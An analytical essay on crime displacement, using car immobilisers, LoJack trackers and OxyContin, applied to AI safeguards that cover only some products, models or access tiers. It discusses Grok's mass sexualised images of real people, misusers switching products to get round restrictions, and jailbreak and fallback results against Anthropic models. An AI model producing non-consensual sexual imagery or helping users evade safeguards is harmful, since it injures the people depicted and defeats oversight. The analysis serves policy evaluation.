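Simply comparing cars with and without the device can mislead in the same way as the purse-theft comparison. When thieves switch to unprotected cars, the device looks more effective than it is. CrimeSolutions, which rates crime programmes for the US Justice Department, calls immobilisers in Australia "Effective" because they reduced theft of equipped cars compared with theft of other cars. That comparison can't show how much total car theft fell.

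Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) estimated the overall effect in the Netherlands in *The Engine Immobilizer*, using data on thefts and registrations of individual car models from 1995 to 2008. Owners who choose extra security may differ from those who don't, for example by living in areas with more theft. The law removed this problem because whether a car had the device now depended on when it was built. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, so van Ours and Vollaard could compare cars built just before and just after the change. The comparison is sound if no other security feature spread as suddenly in those years. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that central locking and car alarms spread much more slowly in Britain, where the same law applied.

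In an earlier version of their paper, van Ours and Vollaard concluded that immobilisers had cut car theft by 50 percent on average, after subtracting the thefts that moved to older cars. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), they lowered the estimate to 40 percent. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. They described the displacement to older cars as substantial during the first ten years, so a measure can displace a good deal of crime and still greatly reduce the total. They found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles.

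Morgan and colleagues compared seven countries. They estimated when half the vehicles in each country had immobilisers, then looked at how recorded vehicle thefts changed over the five years before and after that point.

| Country | Half of vehicles protected | Change in the five years before | Change in the five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
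| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell by at least a third in all seven countries once half the vehicles had the device, but five of them reached that point in the same year, so some other international trend might explain their results. The United States and Canada provide stronger evidence because they reached it six years later and their large falls also came later. The table does not show that anything special happens at 50 percent, which is just the threshold that Morgan and colleagues used.

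England and Wales is the least clear case. Vehicle theft there began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5 percent of vehicles had immobilisers, and burglary fell at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute at least a quarter, and possibly as much as half, of the drop in vehicle theft to immobilisers.

Car thefts in Australia kept rising until 2001, more than ten years after the first cars with immobilisers appeared. Morgan and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement can wipe out the benefits for years while many cars are still unprotected. To speed up adoption, Western Australia subsidised immobilisers for existing cars from 1997. Few owners took up the offer, so in 1999 the state made the device compulsory for new cars and for almost any used car that changed hands. Thefts fell earlier there than in the rest of the country, as one would expect if coverage of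 old cars matters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the state's thefts had arguably begun to decline in 1995, before the subsidy began.

Partial protection may achieve little at first because it adds little to a thief's search until most cars have it. Suppose a thief can recognise unprotected cars and checks cars at random until he finds one. If a share p of the cars has protection, he has to check 1/(1 − p) cars on average. That is 1.6 cars when 37 percent have protection, as in London in 1973, 2 at 50 percent, 5.3 at 81 percent and 20 at 95 percent.

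By this reasoning, a fleet with half its cars protected should still be easy to steal from, so a scarcity of unprotected cars alone can't explain the large falls in the table. One likely reason for them is that a thief wants only some kinds of car, so the relevant share is the protected share of those cars. As van Ours and Vollaard note, thieves who sell cars mostly want fairly new ones, and within a few years of the law no new cars were easy to steal.

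The remaining thefts were sometimes worse. Morgan and colleagues found that some committed offenders switched to burglary and robbery to get car keys once they could no longer start a car without one. In the formula for net harm, such cases have a small diversion share but a high harm per crime, and a count of stolen cars would not show that greater harm.

### Hidden and publicised trackers

Sellers introduced the LoJack car tracker in two very different ways, which makes it possible to study the effect of visibility. The device is a small radio transmitter hidden in the car. It starts transmitting only after the owner reports a theft, and searchers follow the signal to the car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one.

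Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined how car theft changed where LoJack was available. Thieves could not avoid the equipped cars, so a car with the device was as likely to be stolen as one without it. Any overall fall in theft therefore benefited all car owners in the area. Ayres and Levitt found that theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state. LoJack reached different American cities in different years, starting in Massachusetts in 1986, which helps separate its effect from nationwide trends.

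LoJack's effect on theft was surprisingly large for a device that so few people had. Five years after it entered a market, it was typically in less than 2 percent of registered vehicles. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) reports Ayres and Levitt's estimate that 2 percent coverage reduced theft by 60 percent.

Ayres and Levitt's explanation is that many thieves steal large numbers of cars. A thief who takes one car at random has a 2 percent chance of taking one with a tracker, but a thief who takes 100 has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Workshops that break up stolen cars for parts may handle hundreds a month, so a single tracker could lead the police to the whole business.

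Morgan and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that LoJack reduced theft by so much. In four of the ten states that had LoJack by 1994, vehicle theft had peaked before the device arrived. New York City's thefts had already been falling for three years when it arrived, and Miami's kept rising for several years afterwards. Boston best fits the claim that LoJack reduced theft, since thefts there fell from 1986 while violent crime kept rising until 1991. Ayres and Levitt's finding that LoJack reduced theft is more secure than their estimate of how much.

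In Mexico, Ford made an exclusive agreement with the local LoJack company and began fitting LoJack to certain models in 2001, at no extra charge. The scheme covered only four states, including those containing Mexico City and Guadalajara. The device was as well hidden as in the United States, but Ford dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could know too.

Gonzalez-Navarro studied this scheme using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, matched to sales of each model in each state. He could not use the other states as a control group because thieves might have moved to them, so he compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for differences between models and for trends in each state. This method assumes that nothing else changed the risk to those cars when the scheme began. The risk had been flat until then, which supports the assumption.

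| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

The risk of theft for the equipped cars fell by 48 percent. In other states, the same models became 52 percent more likely to be stolen. This amounted to 22 extra thefts, or 18 percent of the 119 prevented. The increase was concentrated in the nearest third of these states, within 320 kilometres, where the risk rose by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models. This makes sense if thieves were supplying a spare-parts market, because a dealer who needs parts for a Ford Windstar has no use for a different car.

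The 18 percent figure covers only one destination. Other models accounted for far more thefts to begin with, so even a modest shift towards them could outweigh the other effects, and the estimates for them are imprecise. With a standard error of 236, the change for other models in the four states could plausibly be anywhere from about 760 fewer thefts a year to 165 more. An increase of 165 would more than cancel the 119 prevented. The best estimate is a decrease, so the study provides no positive evidence of such a shift, but it can't rule one out.

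Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the difference between the two countries to visibility. An American thief could not avoid LoJack by choosing a different car, but could lower the risk by stealing fewer cars or working in a city without the system. A Mexican thief could cross a state border and steal the same model there. The explanation is convincing, but it relies on comparing two countries with different police forces and markets for stolen cars, and the two studies used different methods.

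A detail of the Mexican scheme supports this. Ford paid for only the first year of the tracking service, and just 60 percent of owners renewed it after that. Thieves could not see who had renewed. The scheme reduced the risk of theft by 51 percent in the first year and 44 percent in the second, so the cars whose owners had stopped paying seem to have kept much of the benefit. Thieves may not have known that the service had to be renewed, but either way, the unprotected cars benefited from looking like the protected ones.

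Immobilisers fall between these two cases. A passer-by can't see one, but as van Ours and Vollaard point out, a thief can guess from a car's age whether it has one, and Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is. Thieves could therefore move to older cars, as they did after the British steering locks. Car alarms seem to have had a similar effect. In a 1992 British survey that Morgan and colleagues cite, 34 percent of car thieves said that any alarm would put them off, but many of those who would avoid a car with an alarm said they would find another car.

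### Reviews and displacement over long distances

Reviews of many projects suggest that the partial displacement in these cases is fairly typical. Hesseling's 1994 review covered 55 studies. According to Morgan and colleagues' summary, 33 of them found some displacement, but it never cancelled out the whole benefit. Another 16 found neither displacement nor diffusion of benefits, and six found diffusion without displacement. Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review of 102 projects found that displacement and diffusion were about equally common, and Grove and colleagues found a similar balance in 2012.

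Sceptics can object that most of these evaluators looked only at the surrounding area. Few checked whether offenders had switched to other types of crime, and fewer than 10 percent checked whether they had switched to other times. An offender who travelled further or switched to another type of crime would therefore look like one who had stopped. Mexico shows that this problem is serious, because an evaluator who studied only the streets around Guadalajara would have missed the thefts that moved to other states.

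National figures provide a partial answer, because a thief who leaves one town for another still appears in the national total, and the totals fell as immobilisers spread. The Mexican increase was also strongest in the nearest states, which fits offenders preferring places they know and can reach easily. These figures do not show whether offenders turned to other crimes, but Morgan and colleagues found no sign of a large shift in the national trends. For example, when new laws and enforcement in England and Wales made stolen metal harder to sell in 2012, metal theft fell markedly and the trend in other thefts hardly changed.

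The national figures come from measures that eventually reached most of the targets in a country, while the projects in the reviews mostly protected a single place. Neither exactly matches a company that permanently protects some of its products and leaves similar ones open. The closest cases are Mexico's publicised car models and Britain's new cars in the early 1970s, and in both the protection probably displaced some theft.

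### From cars to AI models

AI developers can extend protection much faster than car manufacturers could. Immobilisers took eight to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can in principle add a classifier to all of them in one update, so it has less reason to accept a long period of partial coverage.

The closest precedent is the activation lock that Apple introduced in a 2013 software update, which makes a stolen iPhone much less useful to a thief. Within three months, almost 80 percent of iPhones had the update. Thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7 percent in the year before the launch. Morgan and colleagues report that they fell by 24 percent in the year after it, even though the update didn't protect other makers' phones. However, there was no comparison group, and nobody had checked whether some thieves had switched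 to stealing other things.

People who misuse AI can also switch targets faster than car thieves can. To get around the Mexican scheme, someone had to steal a car in another state, and displacement faded with distance. Two chatbots from the same company have no such distance between them, and the developer decides whether to add other barriers, such as an identity check. The finding that displacement is usually partial therefore gives limited reassurance about similar AI products.

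The share of AI deployments with protection is also less informative than the share of cars with protection. A car thief needs a new unprotected car for every theft and has to search longer as these become scarce, but a misuser who finds one unprotected AI product can return to it for every later request and tell others about it. If a developer protects nine of its ten products, the tenth may have room for everyone blocked by the others. Limits on the number of requests or accounts would make the tenth product more like the supply of unprotected cars, because its capacity could then run out.

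The role of motivation probably applies better to AI misuse. Steering locks seem to have stopped joyriders more than professional thieves, so a partial commitment may work best against common misuse by people with little at stake.

The lesson from LoJack is harder to apply. It suggests that a developer should avoid advertising which deployments have weaker safeguards, but outsiders can't check a public commitment unless it states its scope. Secrecy would also achieve little if the only safeguard is a refusal. A car thief who guesses wrong about a tracker may be arrested, whereas someone testing whether an AI product refuses usually loses only a little time finding out.

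Monitoring is closer to LoJack, because it can record a request without changing the reply. If users know that the company monitors some of its deployments but can't tell which, they have to treat every harmful request as risky, even one to an unmonitored deployment. How well this would deter them depends on the penalty. Losing an account is much milder than arrest, especially for someone who can open another account the same day.

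## Commitments limited to some products or model versions

If a developer's products share an account and a model, a user blocked in a protected product can openly switch to an unprotected one in seconds without giving anything up. Switching to a weaker model that the commitment doesn't cover can be just as easy, often through a menu in the same product, but it leaves the user with a worse tool.

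### One image model behind three products

By late 2025 people could use Grok in three ways, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). They could use the chatbot built into the social network X, tag the @Grok account in an X post to get a reply, or use the standalone Grok app and website run by X's sister company xAI. All three had used the same image model since July 2025, and users could link their X and xAI accounts through single sign-on.

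Just before Christmas, X put an edit button on images, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone website, where they could alter the picture and post the result on X. The companies themselves had therefore linked the products. Images that @Grok made in a public thread were still public by default, while images from the other two products stayed private unless the user shared them.

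Requests to the @Grok account rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

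The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, which extrapolates to about three million. This figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could easily move that estimate by two or three thousand in either direction.

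A third count supports the order of magnitude. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 a day. The New York Times estimate averages 200,000 a day. The counts are of sexualised images, and the Center's definition included swimwear, so not every image was illegal or made without consent. They also cover only images the @Grok account posted publicly. Nobody published a comparable count for the standalone product.

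### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The games site Kotaku found that the edit button and the standalone Grok site and app still worked without payment, although Grok's replies said a subscription was required. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, reached the same conclusion in *Grok’d*. The centre's analysts could use the website without logging in, paying or proving their age, and one altered a childhood photograph of themselves.

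Critics mostly objected that the paywall let anyone who paid go on as before. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that they called it "insulting" and "not effective". CIR saw one advantage in the paywall, because billing details make a user easier to trace and to keep out after a ban. That advantage disappears if the same user can use Grok anonymously on the website.

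X announced a wider block on 14 and 15 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports that the @Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal.

The announcement did not make clear whether the standalone product would change. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that Guardian reporters then uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to the standalone version and asked it to put them in bikinis. It went further than they had asked and produced short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters could post on X with no sign of moderation. Conger and her colleagues also found that the restrictions did not extend to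 the app or the website.

### Did users move?

The best before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. It published its first sample in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and later figures in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The table lists these figures alongside what the Canadian regulator learned from the companies.

| Date | @Grok account or X | Standalone app and website | Source |
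|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January, before any limit | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire | No count | AI Forensics |
| 13 to 14 January, after the paywall | Under 10% | No count | AI Forensics |
| 19 to 20 January, after the wider block | No count | Most of 2,000 conversations contained nudity or sexual activity | AI Forensics |
| Up to 6 March | X had removed 126 abusive posts after reports from Canada | xAI had no reliable way to count | Privacy Commissioner of Canada |

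Misuse of the @Grok account clearly fell. The share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped from 53 to 10 percent, and most or all of that drop came before X announced the wider block. AI Forensics infers that X had already introduced some safeguards. The number of images fell too. Verified users made 22 percent of them before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users kept requesting images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the number of images of people in minimal attire fell to about 4 percent of its earlier level (0.22 × 10/53). New subscribers would make the fall smaller.

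The 2,000 conversations show that people were using the standalone product to make sexual images after the block, but not that those people came from X, because there is no earlier sample to compare them with. The conversations may also be unrepresentative, since outsiders can normally see only what users choose to share. This use began before the first restriction. xAI had allowed adult content on the product since August 2025, and AI Forensics and the magazine Wired reported explicit material there on 7 January.

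Downloads do not settle the question either. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimates that people downloaded the Grok app seven million times from Apple's App Store in January, which put it in the top ten there for the first time. Some may have downloaded it because X had blocked them, and others because they had heard about Grok in the news. The monthly total also doesn't separate downloads before 9 January from those after.

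The published evidence shows that the other route stayed open and that people used it, but not how many switched to it. xAI could not tell the Canadian regulator how many harmful images its standalone product had made, so even the company may not know.

There are reasons to expect much of the misuse to move to the standalone product. It was free, it used the same image model, and newspapers around the world explained that it still worked. But many users in the surge seem to have been following a fashion. More than half of the requests that CIR collected on 7 January contained similar or repeated wording, often copied almost word for word. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the mentions of @Grok were replies to other people's posts, so much of the appeal may have been humiliating someone in front of an audience. An image made in private serves that purpose less well, although the user can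 still post it by hand.

The harm per image also differed between the products. AI Forensics describes the standalone material as far more explicit than anything the @Grok account produced, but an image kept private does less damage than one that appears automatically under the victim's own post. Someone who moved to the standalone product may have done less harm than before if they kept the results private, but did more if they posted a more explicit video on X.

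xAI could use these dates to check whether users with linked accounts moved to the standalone product. Between 9 and 14 January, the paywall blocked unverified users but not verified ones. If the paywall displaced people, sexual requests on the standalone product should have risen more among unverified users than among verified users during that period. This comparison would miss everyone who used the website without an account.

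*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines a section of the message board 4chan where people ask others to make sexual fakes. It compares the number of posts there with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other data series used to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Posts were below the control until mid-April, overtook it after 28 April and kept rising through May, with an average excess of about 3,300. In a sample of the posts, 86 percent were requests for sexual images made without consent. The study gives evidence of a rise at one possible destination, which the Grok case lacks, but it doesn't trace individuals either.

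The restriction on X also did not fully work on X itself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes tests in which a reporter got Grok to undress pictures of him in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 Wired found the platform still hosting explicit fakes of celebrities that users had made with Grok's image tool. A misuser might therefore have succeeded by trying again on X, without moving to another deployment.

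### Why the line ran between X and the app

The restriction left out products that the law also left out. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks of their services. AI Forensics notes that the act did not cover Grok's own website and mobile apps, and warns that pressure on X alone leaves the harmful capability available there. CIR describes the same problem in Britain, where the Online Safety Act appears to apply to an image generator only when it is part of a regulated service such as a social network. No document shows that xAI limited the restriction for this reason, but a company trying to satisfy X's regulators had little legal incentive to extend it.

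X defined the scope of its own risk assessments even more narrowly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that platforms should not be free to leave integrated products out of their assessments. xAI had meanwhile signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. That chapter lists child abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the risks to consider, and it covers models, so it should apply whichever product uses the model.

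The authorities have been slow to settle who was responsible for what. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case page of the British regulator Ofcom, showed no provisional finding in October. The Canadian Privacy Commissioner reached a conclusion in June, accepting that the companies had by then added several layers of safeguards but finding that they had not demonstrated how well these worked.

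### Cyber misuse across Anthropic's products

For cyberattacks, there is at least a rough picture of which products misusers choose. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample was not random.

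They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up scores for how threatening the person or group appears, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. The total measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Eighty percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can both write and run commands. The others used only the chat product or the API. Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk among accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only the coding tools.

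Suppose Anthropic had promised strong cyber safeguards for its chat product alone. About 666 of the 832 accounts were already using a product that would have stayed unprotected. Displacement would hardly matter for these users, because the pledge would not have blocked most of what they did. Those who used only chat could have switched to a product where others had about the same risk score, so the pledge would have prevented harm mainly by making some of them give up rather than switch.

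Both figures have limitations. Programming sessions probably leave more detailed records than chats do, and the study selected accounts for detail, so 80 percent may overstate Claude Code's share of cyber misuse. The study also doesn't give the number of people using each product, so readers can't tell whether a Claude Code user is more likely to be a misuser. And because it covers only accounts serious enough to ban and describe in detail, it may leave out milder cases in which the products differ.

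The most dangerous group in the data, an espionage operation that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. It used about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts, but it stood out because it had connected Claude Code to other tools so that the model carried out much of the attack itself. A person restricted to the chat product would have had to do more of that work by hand. In the hands of attackers like this, the coding tool or the programming interface may well be more dangerous than the chat product, even if the average scores are the same.

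None of this measures displacement. The study describes which products people used over a year, but it does not compare their choices before and after a safeguard was introduced. Somebody may have chosen Claude Code because the chat had refused them, or because it is the better tool for programming. The study also does not follow anyone after the ban. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but that is a change in what the detected misusers did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it.

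Anthropic seems to have the data for a first test. The risk score combines an account's activity in all three products, so the company could study accounts that used more than one. It could compare how often the same people took a similar request to Claude Code shortly after the chat refused with how often they did so after it answered normally. A much higher rate after refusals would be evidence of displacement within one company.

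### Exempting weaker models

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models on the same day with different levels of protection. Claude Opus 4, the stronger one, received AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including classifiers that screened requests and answers in real time. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level, ASL-2. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out, as it could for Sonnet 4.

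Anthropic soon extended ASL-3 protection to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, but not to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October. By June 2026 it was also dividing its models by cyber ability. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards on its "most capable models" that block prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, as they arrive. The company was also studying its strongest model's offensive abilities before offering it to the wider public. Less capable models have weaker protection, although Anthropic bans accounts that misuse them. Claude Fable 5, released in the same month, sends some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

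The argument for such a division is that a person planning an attack can already use textbooks, search engines and other software. If a weak model adds nothing to these, blocking its use prevents no harm, and it does not matter if a safeguard on the strong model leads the attacker to switch to the weak one. Strict safeguards also use computing power and sometimes block a legitimate chemist or security engineer. On this argument, a developer should focus its effort on models that make a real difference to what an attacker can do.

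Exempting only weaker models keeps the formula's harm per misuse at the destination low. If 80 percent of the people blocked on the strong model switch to a weak one that lets them do 5 percent as much harm, the safeguard keeps 96 percent of its effect, so displacement is high by count but almost nil by harm. A product exemption does much worse when the same model runs in both products.

The argument depends on knowing how capable the weak model is, and capability tests can be wrong. Testers may have too little time or miss a method that brings out more of the model's ability, and people can later connect the model to tools that did not exist during testing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the weak model is as dangerous as the strong one. Its expected harm per misuse then rises from 5 percent of the strong model's to 14.5 percent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1). About two thirds of that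 comes from the possibility that the developer's test was wrong. The safeguard would still keep 88 percent of its expected effect, so the possibility of error does not refute the argument.

A developer can reduce this risk by leaving a margin below the threshold, as Anthropic did when it applied safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model had reached it. The developer has to apply that margin to the exempt model as well. A model just below the threshold deserves more suspicion than one far below it, and the developer should retest it when better tools appear.

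The other objection is that many crimes don't require a strong model. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, the most common specific activity in the study. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from a compromised computer to others on the same network. The study period began two months before Anthropic released Opus 4, so the earliest accounts must have used weaker models. Today, a model that isn't considered advanced could provide the kind of help those accounts received.

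However, the same data give some support to the capability argument. Medium- and high-risk accounts increased while the available models were improving, and Guru and colleagues found that less skilled people were increasingly using models for live operations inside networks. If capability drove part of that rise, restricting the best models would limit the more serious attacks even while ordinary malware continued. The study does not break its results down by model version, so it cannot separate the effect of more capable models from that of better detection.

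An exemption for weaker models is easier to defend for biological weapons than for fraud or common malware. Below some level of ability, a model may hardly help with biological weapons at all, but a weak model may already do everything that fraud or common malware requires, so a person who switches to it loses nothing. A single cutoff for exempting a company's models therefore cannot be right for both kinds of misuse. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards partly avoided this problem by covering only a narrow group of weapons, so users could infer little from them about how well a model resisted fraud.

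### OxyContin and the more harmful substitute

When a commitment covers only some products or versions, the alternative is usually no more dangerous than what the developer protected. In a well-studied case from American drug policy, the alternative was more dangerous. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly. People who misused it crushed or dissolved the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Other opioid painkillers and heroin were still available.

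Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states. The new tablets reached every state at the same time but mattered more where more people had been misusing OxyContin. Alpert and her colleagues used national drug surveys from before the change to measure misuse in each state, then followed deaths there. If the new tablets pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, and only after 2010.

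They found that OxyContin misuse fell more in the heavily exposed states and that heroin deaths there rose faster. The pattern followed earlier misuse of OxyContin specifically, rather than of painkillers in general, which makes a broader opioid problem in those states a less likely explanation. They estimated that the reformulation could account for as much as 80 percent of the threefold increase in heroin deaths in the years after 2010.

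Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. Using statistical tests to identify the month in which each trend changed, they found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths also grew more in areas where people had greater access to both opioids and heroin before the reformulation. They estimated that each opioid death the new tablets prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the combined number did not fall.

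Both studies rest on the assumption that nothing else caused the same pattern. Heroin supply was changing in these years, and some states were closing clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone. These changes could explain part of the increase if they were strongest in the areas with the most OxyContin misuse. But the two studies used different comparisons and found effects in the same direction, so the case for substantial displacement to heroin is strong, though the exact share is less certain.

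Heroin deaths can completely offset the fall in OxyContin deaths even if only some of the people who gave up OxyContin switched to heroin. Some people stopped, some took the new tablets whole and some moved to other painkillers. If a quarter of the blocked users took up heroin and deaths from other drugs stayed the same, their risk of death would have to be four times what it had been with OxyContin to keep total deaths unchanged. If half switched, their risk would only have to double. We can't tell from the two studies which combination occurred, because they used data on states and areas and didn't follow individual users over time. They do show why an evaluator who looked only at OxyContin would have recorded a success.

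Deaths over a short period are also only one measure. Tablets that are harder to misuse may keep some people from becoming addicted, and that benefit could take years to appear. But a larger heroin market can attract people who never took OxyContin.

This case is more severe than most AI misuse for two reasons. Many of the users were dependent on opioids, so giving up was much harder for them than for someone who had copied a request from a thread on X. Heroin also came from an illegal market where nobody controlled its strength, so it is more like an unmonitored model from outside the company than a second product from the same developer.

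A developer that restricts one product may still offer a more harmful alternative. Standalone Grok made more explicit images than the restricted account on X, and Claude Code can carry out steps of an attack that a chat user would have to perform by hand. If a commitment covers the less powerful product and exempts the more powerful one, a modest amount of displacement can cancel the benefit. For example, if each misuse of the exempt product does three times as much harm, the benefit is gone once a third of the blocked users switch to it.

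## Commitments that differ by access tier

Someone whom a public model refuses can't switch to the version for approved security researchers as easily as people whom Grok refused on X could open the Grok website. They have to pass the vetting, use a legitimate member's access, or do without that version.

The diversion share for a closed tier therefore depends on how people get in. If a is the share of blocked misusers who apply, e is the share of those applicants whom the developer wrongly admits, and t is the share of blocked misusers who use somebody else's access, then

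d = a × e + t

Suppose 10 percent of blocked misusers apply for access, the developer wrongly admits 5 percent of those applicants, and another 1 percent of blocked misusers get hold of a member's account. Then 1.5 percent of the blocked misuse moves into the vetted tier. Halving the vetting errors would lower this only to 1.25 percent, because most of the misusers in the tier got in through members' accounts. In this example, the developer would gain more from better account security and monitoring.

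### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable, but Mythos was only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, starting with the members of Project Glasswing, who had been using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model with the same weights, so any difference in what their users can do comes from the safeguards.

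Classifiers check whether each request to Fable concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also added a fallback for requests about building frontier language models, and it kept its older classifiers, which block a narrow set of requests about chemical and biological weapons outright.

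A Glasswing member who sends Mythos a cybersecurity request gets the full model's answer. The company's planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards, so a misuser admitted as a biologist would still have trouble using the model for hacking.

Anthropic reported that fallback happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure doesn't measure misuse, because the company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests. The average also includes users who never mention security or biology, so a professional who tests networks for weaknesses might still trigger the classifiers in most sessions.

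The public safeguards seem to be hard to defeat. Outside bug hunters tested them for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test. Someone who can defeat the public safeguards has no need to get into the restricted tier, but if the safeguards hold, the restricted version is a valuable target. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons.

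### When fallback lowers harm

Fallback is displacement planned by the developer, who sends every flagged request to a chosen weaker model. The diversion share is therefore close to one, and the result depends almost entirely on how much harm the weaker model allows. Fallback lowers harm only where Opus is less useful to a misuser than Fable.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* probably overstates the case in saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Johnson, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, cites a test in which Opus, without guardrails, produced a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for the Firefox browser 8.8 percent of the time and a partial one 68.8 percent of the time. Opus has its own cyber safeguards in normal use, so a member of the public should succeed less often. Still,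 the weaker model has some of the dangerous ability, and a low success rate is less reassuring if a user can try many times.

For easier tasks, fallback may not make any difference. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Passing these requests to Opus therefore wouldn't have prevented any harm. Anthropic still blocks such tasks, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It ran these comparisons while export controls were keeping Fable offline, so it had a strong interest in showing that the problem was minor.

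It is less clear whether falling back to Opus is better than refusing. A refused user could select Opus by hand, so fallback gives no one new access. But it saves users that step, and some would have given up after a refusal. In its favor, fallback gives users less reason to switch to a model that Anthropic can't monitor.

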